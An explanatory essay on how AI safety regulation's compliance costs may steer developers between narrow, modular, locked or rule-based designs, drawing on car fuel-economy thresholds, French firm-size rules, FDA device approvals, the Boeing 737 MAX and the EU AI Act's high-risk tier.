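# How safety compliance burdens steer which AI architectures developers choose to build

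## What does it mean for a rule to steer the design of an AI system?

AI safety regulation requires developers to test, document, monitor or restrict their systems. How much money and time this takes depends on what the developer has built. Testing a chatbot that will answer any question takes much more work than testing a program that sorts letters by postcode, and it has no obvious end. When two designs would both serve the customer, a rule that places a heavier burden on one makes the other more attractive, whether or not legislators intended this. The rule then acts as a selection pressure, making some designs more common because they are cheaper, faster or safer to bring to market.

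The pressure acts on an AI system's architecture, meaning its components, which of them are learned from data, how they connect, and whether they change after release.

### The designs

The simplest design is a deterministic pipeline, such as an income-tax calculator, which follows a fixed sequence of steps written in advance and gives the same output for the same input. A narrow model is built and approved for one task or a few closely related ones. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of detecting skin cancer. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and go into many products. The language model behind ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter and then debug a spreadsheet.

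Designs also differ in how they divide the work. A modular system has stages with defined interfaces, and the developer can test each stage separately. Many voice assistants worked this way, with one component turning speech into text, another working out the request, and a third looking up the answer. In an end-to-end system, one learned model maps raw input to final output with no separately specified stages. An end-to-end translation app, for example, takes in spoken Spanish and produces spoken English without converting the speech to text first.

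Models also differ in whether they change during use. A locked model keeps the same parameters, so every change is a new version. The number-plate reader at a car park is usually locked. An updating model changes as it is used, like a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary.

These labels overlap. A skin-cancer detector can be narrow, end-to-end and locked, and it can sit inside a larger system that is none of these. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that this "scaffolding" contributes to the systems' capabilities and risks. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that different companies often assemble agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, by adding tools and memory to a model. Where the law leaves the boundary between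 model and system unclear, duties can fall on the wrong company, on two companies, or on nobody.

### Triggers and duties

A rule can influence design through its trigger, which is the feature that brings a system under the rule, and through its duties, which are what the developer must then do. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish triggers based on how a system is used (screening job applicants), on a property of the model (the amount of computation used to train it), and on the company (its yearly spending on AI research). They prefer the company trigger for the most advanced AI, partly because a developer has an incentive to keep a model just below a technical threshold. A company that spends more than the threshold amount is covered whichever model it builds.

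Triggers influence design most near the threshold, where a small change to a product can remove most of its obligations and save a lot of money. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) recall that Chrysler designed a small car of 2001 to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less burdensome for trucks. They expect firms to try the same thing with the scope, exemptions and categories of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk tiers.

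A redesign of this kind does not necessarily make a system safer. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when duties grow with assessed risk, firms gain a reason to reduce their formal exposure, which may not reduce the harm they might do. So it matters whether a rule has changed how a system works or only how its maker describes it.

### Three ways to write the duties

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the standard classification of duties. It divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes.

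Technology-based rules act on the middle stage and steer firms openly by prescribing a design or a procedure. They can also lead firms to neglect alternatives. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms required to buy a particular pollution filter may come to rely on it and never look for a manufacturing process that uses less of the polluting chemical.

Performance-based rules set a target for the output and let the firm decide how to meet it. They come closest to technological neutrality, the principle that law should set aims without favouring any technical design. But a target is only usable if someone can measure whether the product meets it. Coglianese and Crum think it is reasonable to test an AI-assisted car brake in the same way as any other brake, and that such a test is much harder to devise for a general-purpose model because its uses vary so widely. A performance rule is therefore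 easier to apply to a narrow product than to a general-purpose one, even when its text mentions no design.

Management-based rules require firms to plan for hazards by identifying them, writing procedures to deal with them, keeping records and revising the plan. The US workplace-safety agency adopted such a rule for dangerous chemicals in 1992, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 had prompted regulators to look for new methods. Firms holding more than a specified quantity of a listed chemical must analyse each process separately for what could go wrong, certify their procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. The rule doesn't dictate how to build a plant, but a plant with fewer hazardous processes needs fewer analyses, and one that keeps its stocks below the specified quantity is exempt.

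Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules make most sense where regulators cannot easily measure the output and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed technology to suit them all. Coglianese and Crum find both conditions in AI and recommend this type of rule, which they compare to a leash that a person has to keep holding. They also say the rule should reflect the range of tasks a model can perform. If so, a rule that lets developers choose their methods still burdens some more than others. A developer who must list the foreseeable harms of a skin-cancer detector has a much shorter list to write than the developer of a general-purpose model.

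Actual laws mix these types of rules. Coglianese and Crum find that the AI Act combines bans on some uses, a prescriptive standard for the statistical properties of training data, and a duty to run a continuous risk management process.

### From duty to design choice

Pressure reaches the developer through four channels: direct cost, delay, uncertainty about approval, and liability.

Direct cost is the easiest compliance burden to see. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) divides it into administrative costs, such as producing required paperwork, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Even ordinary materials can carry these costs. The paper cites an estimate that puts the quality-assurance premium in nuclear plants at 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel.

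When approval is slow, it is usually also uncertain. Braeutigam (1979), in *The effect of uncertainty in regulatory delay on the rate of innovation*, noted that a regulated firm starting work on something new does not know whether the technology will succeed, how long the regulator will delay it, or how much benefit will be left for the firm. A familiar design reduces at least some of these doubts. ITIF (2011), a US think tank, found in a review of regulation and innovation that firms often prefer to comply through incremental changes, because attempts at radical innovation fail more often.

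Liability is the prospect of paying for harm after release. It can lead developers to choose a design whose behaviour they could reconstruct in court, or just as easily whichever design causes fewer accidents.

An invented example shows how these costs affect a developer's choice of design. The developer can build design A or design B for the same market. All figures are in millions.

| | Design A | Design B |
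|---|---|---|
| Value in the market | 10 | 7 |
| Cost to build | 3 | 2 |
| Cost to make compliant | 4 | 0.5 |
| Profit without the rule | 7 | 5 |
| Profit with the rule | 3 | 4.5 |
| Profit with the rule, market twice as large | 13 | 11.5 |

The rule leads the developer to build B instead of A, although customers value A more and no clause forbids A. Compliance costs 3.5 more for A than for B, which outweighs A's lead of 2. If both designs had cost 4 to make compliant, A would still have come out ahead, by 3 to 1. A burden that falls equally on all designs can stop a project, but it doesn't change which design the developer prefers.

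The last row doubles the market but keeps the costs of building and compliance the same, and A again earns more. If the market is *s* times its original size, A earns 10*s* − 7 under the rule and B earns 7*s* − 2.5. The two earn the same at *s* = 1.5 with the rule and at *s* = 1/3 without it. The rule therefore changes the decision only for developers whose market is between a third and one and a half times the original size. Developers with smaller markets build B with or without the rule, and those with larger markets build A.

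Fixed compliance costs therefore steer small firms more than large ones. O'Keefe and Frazier note that large firms bear such costs more easily than startups, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that putting the burden of proof on AI providers may strengthen well-resourced incumbents. A legislature can offset this by applying the rule only to big developers or expensive models.

The same arithmetic applies to the other channels. Suppose there are no compliance costs, but A needs a permit, and the developer learns whether it is granted only after paying to build. If the chance of approval is 80 percent, A's expected profit is 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, the same as B's. A delay that reduced A's value by a fifth, or an extra 2 in expected damages, would also eliminate A's lead. Unlike the cost of paperwork, the loss from delay grows with the market. If waiting reduced A's value by 30 percent,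 A would be worth no more than B at any scale and would still cost more to build, so even the largest firm would choose B.

The example's result depends heavily on its first row. If customers valued A at 15, A would earn 8 under the rule against B's 4.5, and the rule would change nothing. Differences in performance and demand can easily outweigh differences in compliance costs. Those costs can also change over time. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the computer-based part of compliance, including safety tests and reports. This would narrow the gap in compliance costs between designs where the gap comes from desk work, but would do less where the rule requires physical trials or a long wait.

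A firm can also respond to a rule without redesigning its system. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe firms that adapt the product, move the regulated activity to another country or leave the market. They judge moving abroad to be fairly rare.

### Five parts of control

Many safety rules are meant to keep a system under human control, so it matters whether the designs they favour are more controllable. Controllability is how well people can predict, inspect, correct, limit and stop a system. A design can be good for one of these and poor for another.

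Predicting a system means knowing beforehand what it will do with a given input, and inspecting it means finding out how it reached an output. The tax calculator is easy to predict and inspect, at least while its rules are few enough to read. Correcting a system means changing its behaviour without spoiling something else. Locking a model makes it easier to predict but can make it harder to correct. Last month's tests still apply because the model hasn't changed, but the developer can fix a fault only by issuing a new version, which may need its own approval.

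Limiting a system means restricting what it can do or access, as a bank does when it caps the payments a piece of software can make. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues from European data protection law that a firm using autonomous AI cannot rely on policies for reviewing the AI's decisions and must use technical restrictions on what the AI can process. It also describes correcting undesired behaviour in autonomous systems as still a research topic. If that is right, limits have to prevent some of the undesired behaviour that developers cannot yet correct.

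Stopping a system means ending its operation in time and leaving things in a safe state, which takes more than an off switch. In Coglianese and Crum's account of the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine what she was. The person whose job was to take over could in principle have stopped the car, but was allegedly watching television on a phone.

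### Grades of evidence

Even if a rule gives developers a reason to change a design, they may not change it. Evidence that a developer did comes in four grades.

The strongest evidence that a rule steers design is a change in behaviour at a legal threshold. If a duty begins at some threshold, and many products fall just below it but few just above, the rule is the likely cause, because there is no reason for engineering costs or customer demand to change abruptly at a number a legislator picked. Economists use this method to study taxes. It works only where the law sets a precise threshold and someone can observe the products on both sides.

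A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because other things change in the meantime. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that concluded that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play Store. Such a finding is only as reliable as its estimate of what would have happened without the law, and a comparison group that the law did not affect makes that estimate much better.

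A rule may also appear among a developer's stated reasons for a decision. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) collected cases of AI projects that organisations had abandoned. Legal or regulatory concerns figured in 37 of 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents, but in only 1 of 17 from the researchers' own survey of practitioners, and that respondent had also ticked all five other categories. Practitioners cited technical difficulties, organisational problems and lack of resources far more often. The survey is small, and five of its 17 cases were projects that went ahead against the respondent's judgment. The sources also cover different kinds of project. Most of the database projects had become public before they ended, which exposed them to regulators and critics, while many of the survey projects ended early and quietly.

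Developers may also give only some of their reasons. When Stanford withdrew its language model Alpaca, which critics had faulted for misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Chappidi and Singh were studying abandonment, so they left out systems that the developer had only altered, such as HireVue's hiring software, from which the company removed facial analysis, even though those cases would show the most about design.

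Correlation is the weakest evidence that a rule steers design. If nearly all the AI products in a heavily regulated field are narrow, the regulation may be responsible, but developers may also have built narrow products because only narrow tasks had good data and paying customers.

Much of the writing on AI rules and design does not reach even this grade, because it reasons from incentives alone. Yew and colleagues, for example, acknowledged in 2025 that they had found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new, and that they had built much of their case on precedents from other fields.

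## Have compliance rules changed designs in other industries?

Carmakers, medical device firms and aircraft manufacturers have worked under detailed rules for decades, and some have records good enough to show how the rules affected their products. The clearest records are of the weight of Japanese cars.

### Cars that gained weight

Japan has had fuel-economy standards since 1979. A car's target depends on its weight and falls in steps as weight rises. Suppose the target drops from 15 km per litre to 14 at 1,400 kg. A car that weighs 1,380 kg and gets 14.5 km per litre misses its target. If the maker adds 20 kg of equipment, the car burns slightly more fuel but beats its new target. Firms have to meet the standard on average across their sales, so every car that crosses a step this way helps the firm comply.

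Japan's fuel-economy standards loosen in steps as vehicles get heavier. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. Using 10 kg weight bins, they found more than twice as many versions at each step as at the weights around it. In 2009 the government narrowed the steps, mostly from 250 kg to 120 kg, and the clusters moved to the new steps, which suggests that the rule caused the clustering.

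Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added weight to 10 percent of vehicles because of the fuel-economy rule, by 110 kg on average. The rule was meant to save fuel, but the extra weight made some cars use more of it and made them more dangerous to anyone they hit. Ito and Sallee put the cost at around $1 billion a year, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the rule's effect. The average weight of the versions on sale rose by 236 kg, from 1,241 kg in 2001 to 1,477 kg in 2013, but the rule's estimated effect, averaged over all vehicles, is about 11 kg. Most of the increase must have had other causes, and only the clusters make it possible to separate the rule's effect from theirs.

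The method only works, however, when a rule's requirements change in steps. In 2012 the United States began to base its car standards on the area between a vehicle's tyres, using a smooth curve. An American carmaker can still get an easier target by making a car slightly larger, but cars have no particular size to cluster at. The lack of a cluster is therefore poor evidence that a rule has not changed designs.

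The Japanese rule may still have been justified despite the distortion. Meeting a single target for all cars would have cost makers of heavy cars far more than makers of light ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulation, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a flat one when firms could not trade compliance credits, although the added weight cancelled part of the gain. A flat standard with trading avoided that loss.

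### Firms that stayed small

A threshold can also affect research before a firm reaches it. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether firms approaching that size innovate less. They studied 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007, all with 10 to 100 employees when first observed.

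Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dips among firms with just under 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists ran a stronger test on 20,640 exporting manufacturers. They calculated how much foreign demand for each firm's products had grown, using other countries' imports from everywhere except France so that the firm's own success could not affect the measure. Firms usually patented more after demand rose. Those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as one would expect if growth had become expensive for them.

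Aghion and colleagues used these patterns to build a model of the whole economy, in which the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent. The 5.7 percent estimate is much less certain than the dip. It ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 percent depending on how strongly research spending is assumed to affect innovation, and statistical uncertainty in the implied tax widens the range further. The model also leaves out any benefits employees get from the duties.

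The kind of research changed too. The drop did not appear among the 10 percent of patents that later patents cited most. A small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 may not earn enough to cover the cost of the new duties, whereas a breakthrough that doubles the firm will. ITIF's finding that firms prefer to comply through incremental changes concerns a different situation, in which firms had to change a product to satisfy a rule. The French firms could escape the rule by not growing. The result is not settled, because an earlier comparison of multinational companies across countries, which Aghion and colleagues cite, found that employment protection reduced radical innovation and left incremental innovation alone.

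Some of the apparent response may be misreporting. French firms cluster just below 50 employees in the tax records, but the cluster is less visible in social security declarations, which some economists consider harder to manipulate. Aghion and colleagues reply that false reporting is risky, and that their estimate of the overall loss relies mainly on firms well away from the threshold. The same problem could arise when applying the method to AI. If developers report the number that decides whether a rule applies, a cluster just below the limit could reflect changes to their products or only to their reports.

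Many thresholds produce no visible cluster. Aghion and colleagues attribute the unusually clear French pattern to strict enforcement by many inspectors and strong trade unions. Ito and Sallee cite a study of the US Clean Air Act, which exempts firms below a certain size. The study found that firms had moved to less regulated counties but found no evidence that they had kept themselves small.

### The first device of its kind

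Rules can also favour a product for resembling one the regulator already knows. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices before firms can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first device approved in a new product category with the next firm's entry in that category. The first device spent 34 percent longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimates the cost of such a delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

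Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, even though reviewers have more to learn about new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code and were also delayed, although the agency had years of experience with defibrillators.

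The delay seems to arise largely because companies don't know what evidence the regulator will want. In an earlier version of the work, based on approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2014) found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent once the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. FDAnews reports reductions of 6.6 months for drug-coated stents and 2.8 months for heart valves. This suggests that a regulator can shorten the delay for first entrants without lowering its standards, by publishing its requirements earlier.

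Stern measured approval times and which firms entered, but did not observe engineers choosing between designs. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that delay discouraged them, but they may also have had less money for ambitious research. Earlier studies of drugs, which the same agency regulates, had found that pioneers were approved faster, so going first is not always a disadvantage.

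*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides better evidence that approval costs affect what firms develop. The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and firms in one survey reported an average cost of $75 million to get through the process. A Class II device usually only has to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million. Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved a whole type of device, such as soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II.

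He compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in the same class and with others that the FDA reclassified later. He left out changes that manufacturers had requested, because a firm may petition for an easier class when it already has a product in mind. The groups had followed similar trends before the change. Afterward, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups.

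This effect is large, but it differs somewhat from the previous section's example, where a developer gave up design A for design B. The lower burden brought more work on the newly favoured devices, but Rogers found no effect on similar types of device, so inventors do not seem to have abandoned those to work on the favoured ones. He attributes this to specialisation, since many device inventors are doctors who work on the instruments they use themselves.

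### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, easier approval for designs that resemble an approved product contributed to two fatal crashes. An aircraft manufacturer can apply to have a new model approved as a change to an old one, which avoids much of the work of certifying a new aircraft. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the first 737 MAX this way in March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, which dates from the 1960s.

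Pilots also need less training when a new model is similar to the one they already fly. The FAA compares the two models and sets a minimum level of training for the differences. Boeing wanted a level that pilots could complete on a computer, without a flight simulator. The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a contract under which Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

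But the MAX did not handle exactly like its predecessor, because its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS helped the aircraft meet the FAA's handling requirements and made it feel more like the older 737.

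The clearest effect of the training rule was on how Boeing described MCAS. The House committee found a record of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, speed trim, while keeping the name MCAS internally. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power over the tail. That year the company also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff who set the training requirements did not know about the extension.

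MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Lion Air pilots could not have looked up MCAS in their manual, but they could still have stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. To do so, they had to recognise the problem amid several other warnings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure like an older fault they had trained for, and federal guidance allowed for a reaction within four seconds. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA or airlines.

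Knowing about the software was not always enough, either. Boeing issued instructions after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

The meeting record is better evidence of the rule's influence than most stated reasons, because the participants were not writing for the public. It shows that the prospect of training and certification affected what Boeing told people about MCAS. The evidence that this prospect affected the engineering is weaker. The committee also describes an engineer's internal complaint, which alleged that managers had rejected an additional system for checking airspeed partly because it might have required more training. But no training rule obliged Boeing to rely on one sensor. Boeing was also under pressure from Airbus, whose competing aircraft was selling well, and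 airlines would have preferred to avoid simulator time under almost any rule. The committee's majority staff, who wrote the report for its Democratic chair, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

When the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required the plane's MCAS flight-control software to compare readings from two sensors and required pilots to train in a simulator.

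### When a rule covers only one of two substitutes

A developer may also respond to a rule by doing the same job in a way the rule does not cover. The French duties depend on the number of employees, so a firm can avoid them by producing more with the staff it has. Although the duties do not regulate technology, they influenced which technology firms developed. Aghion and colleagues found that firms just below the threshold were more likely to respond to rising demand with patents for automation, even as their other patenting fell. Earlier research had found that firms approaching 50 employees also used more overtime and outsourcing.

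Avionics may offer a closer parallel to AI. Engineers can often perform the same function with software or with logic built into a custom chip. For many years the main assurance standard, DO-178, covered software and had no counterpart for chips. AFuzion, a company that trains avionics developers, explains in its *DO-254 Introduction* that logic in silicon "could potentially avoid" the rigour required of software with nearly the same purpose.

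The response was a hardware standard, DO-254, completed in 2000. According to Lange, whose employer sold design tools to chip engineers, the standard was meant to cover electronics at every level, but the industry thought this would be very costly. The FAA did not recognise it until 2005, and then only for complex custom chips whose failure would have serious enough consequences.

This case is only a plausible example of steering. Engineers could avoid the standard by moving functions from software to chips, but showing that they did so would require a count of the functions moved. The opportunity was also smaller than it looks, because before 2005 regulators sometimes imposed similar requirements on chips for individual aircraft. The episode does show that a regulator can remove an advantage by extending the rule to the substitute, though it must then set a new boundary for the rule. EASA's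 *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, the European regulator's current guidance, sorts hardware into assurance levels, with level A the strictest. Only some of its objectives apply at level C, and developers do not have to follow it at level D.

### Why AI developers may respond differently

A carmaker can add a few kilograms to a car without changing much else. Developers can adjust some features of an AI system almost as finely, including the amount of computation they use to train it, and for those features the Japanese result is a reasonable guide. Architecture is harder to adjust, because replacing an end-to-end system with a modular one means building another product, which may perform much better or much worse. The French rules discouraged some patents with an implied tax of 2.6 percent of profit, but a burden of that size would hardly matter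 to a developer who expected one architecture to earn twice as much as the other.

The medical and aviation cases also depend on a regulator who must approve a product before anyone can sell it. Most AI software needs no such approval, so a developer does not lose seven months of sales by being first. The exceptions, such as AI-enabled medical devices and machine learning in aircraft, are mostly in industries that already had approval systems. The older evidence applies more directly there because developers deal with the same regulators and often the same procedures.

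Even if AI rules change designs, researchers may have trouble detecting it. Ito and Sallee could use a government database that recorded the weight of more than a thousand vehicle versions a year. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and they often keep design details secret. Three or four models just below a legal limit could easily be there by chance.

It is also uncertain whether the safety results would apply to AI. Rogers found no significant increase in serious incidents after devices moved from Class III to Class II, and a decrease after others moved from Class II to the least regulated class, where firms lost a legal defence against injury claims. But his devices were established types whose faults manufacturers had largely discovered, whereas people are still discovering the faults of many AI systems. He warns that relaxing the rules at that earlier stage can both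 encourage innovation and raise the risk.

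## Can a simpler, narrower or human-supervised system stay out of the strict tier?

The EU's AI Act, like the US rules for medical devices, sorts products into classes with very different duties. Among AI systems that developers may lawfully sell, those in the high-risk tier carry the heaviest duties. A developer can try to stay out of that tier by writing fixed rules instead of training a model, giving the model a smaller job, or leaving the final decision to a person. Fixed rules usually work and a smaller job sometimes does, but leaving the decision to a person is not enough on its own. A New York City law on hiring tools is more lenient toward systems with human involvement.

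### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can enter the strict, high-risk tier in two ways. The first is through products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is through a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

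Both routes into the high-risk tier depend on what the system is for, regardless of its architecture. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system complies before they sell it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. One reason was that the technical standards, which give developers a recognised way to comply, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one standard had been published by then.

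The new regulation also gives developers a reason not to change a design. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay on sale for years, while a redesigned version released two months later would have to comply in full. This favours locked models, and it could discourage a developer from fixing a fault if the fix requires a redesign. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

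Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and will only take effect later.

### When fixed rules fall outside the law

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and its definition requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

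In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on this definition. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as a database that filters records by criteria a person has set. They also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula, and very simple predictions, such as forecasting a price from its past average.

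But rule-based software can still count as AI. The Commission included expert systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early medical diagnosis programs. A program that combines hundreds of expert-written rules to reach a diagnosis may therefore fall under the Act, while a checklist that rejects applicants without a driving licence does not, even though each program always gives the same output for the same input.

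Simple statistical models are harder to classify. In a passage on mathematical optimisation, the Commission named linear and logistic regression among the methods outside the definition. It accepted that they can infer but considered them no more than basic data processing. Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses. The passage does not make clear whether a regression that scores people is exempt, so a developer who relies on the passage takes a legal risk.

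Even in the high-risk tier, a developer who doesn't train a model has less to do. The Act's data quality criteria normally apply to training, validation and test data, but if the developer trains no model, they apply only to the test data.

Here the law favours a design that is usually easier to control, though it may not be fairer. A rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment could exclude many mothers. Discrimination law still applies, but the developer has no duty under the AI Act to look for the problem.

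### The exemption for minor tasks

An AI system with a listed use can still escape the tier under Article 6(3). The exemption is available for four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improving work that a person has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detecting departures from past decisions, such as unusual patterns in a teacher's grading;
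- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need.

The developer decides whether its own system qualifies, but must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand this assessment and fine a developer who misclassified a system to avoid the duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes them as a likely benchmark for national authorities.

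The Commission looks mainly at whether a system's output materially influences a decision about a person. A model that only ranks applicants for nursing jobs is high-risk because its ranking influences who gets hired. A general-purpose language model can qualify for the exemption if it is used only for a narrow task, such as filing documents into folders.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting which applicants will be good employees is profiling, though grouping them by age is not necessarily. Most models trained to evaluate individuals are therefore likely to stay in the strict tier, however small their part in the decision.

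In the Commission's view, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, because it does not change the system's purpose. A developer can use the reviewer's role only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

Dividing a system into modules doesn't help either. If several AI components together influence a decision, the Commission would classify them as one system, even if one of them would be exempt on its own. It wants to stop developers from avoiding the rules through system design. A component can still be exempt if it is separable and its output does not influence the decision.

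General-purpose products can enter the strict tier because of how companies sell them. If a developer presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. A line in the terms of service excluding them is not enough if the advertising promotes the chatbot for ranking job applicants. The developer can respond by changing its contracts and marketing rather than the model. An employer that then turns the chatbot into a ranking tool may take on the developer's duties.

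### One recruitment tool in three versions

Suppose a company wants to sell software that helps hospitals recruit nurses. It could build any of these versions:

| Version | What it does | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Rejects applicants whose answers on a form fail conditions set by the hospital, such as holding a nursing licence | Outside the AI Act |
| Document sorter | Uses a language model to read CVs and organise their contents in a searchable database | Exempt under Article 6(3), but the company must document and register it |
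| Candidate ranker | Uses a learned model to score applicants and show recruiters the best five | High-risk |

The Commission's draft includes examples similar to the sorter and the ranker. Its ranker is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because they rely mainly on its scores to choose whom to consider.

These classes do not match how much power each version has over applicants. The fixed-rules version can reject people without anyone looking at their applications, yet the company has no duties under the Act for using it. The sorter rejects nobody, but the company has to document and register it.

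Small changes could move a version into the strict tier. If the company replaced the form with a language model that read each applicant's experience from a CV, the rules would reject people based on facts the model supplied, so the whole system would probably be high-risk. The sorter would probably lose its exemption if its search results ranked applicants by suitability.

The company could also leave the tier by selling to applicants instead. The European Commission says the listed use does not cover a tool that compares an applicant's CV with a job advertisement and shows suggested improvements only to the applicant. The company could use the same model for this as for ranking.

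In one of the Commission's examples, developers would have to make a real design change to get an exemption, moving a decision from the model to a person. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has specified the tasks and qualifications, but not if the program chooses the qualifications itself.

### What it costs to be in the tier

The main official estimate, from a study for the Commission's 2021 proposal, is that the requirements would cost €29,277 for a system worth €170,000, or about 17 percent. Accuracy and robustness accounted for €10,733 of this and human oversight for €7,764, while data, documentation and information for users made up the rest. In the proposal, the Commission estimated a lower cost to developers of €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It counted human oversight separately, as a cost of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the organisation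 using the system.

These figures leave out the quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. By the study's estimate, a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used these numbers in 2021 to warn that a small business could pay up to €400,000.

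Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the official study, disputed this reading. They said that many firms already have a quality management system, and that the 17 percent applies only to a firm that does none of the required work already. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites 17 percent and €400,000 as upper estimates. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which it attributes to the Commission. The study's €29,277 falls within that range.

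These are all forecasts, since no developer has yet had to comply. They suggest that the strict tier will be hardest on a small firm launching its first high-risk product. The 2026 regulation eases that burden somewhat by letting smaller firms use simpler documentation and a quality system proportionate to their size.

Even so, a company whose customers wanted a ranker would rarely sell them a document sorter just to avoid an extra 17 percent in costs. The cost is more likely to matter when the ranking is a minor feature that few customers would miss.

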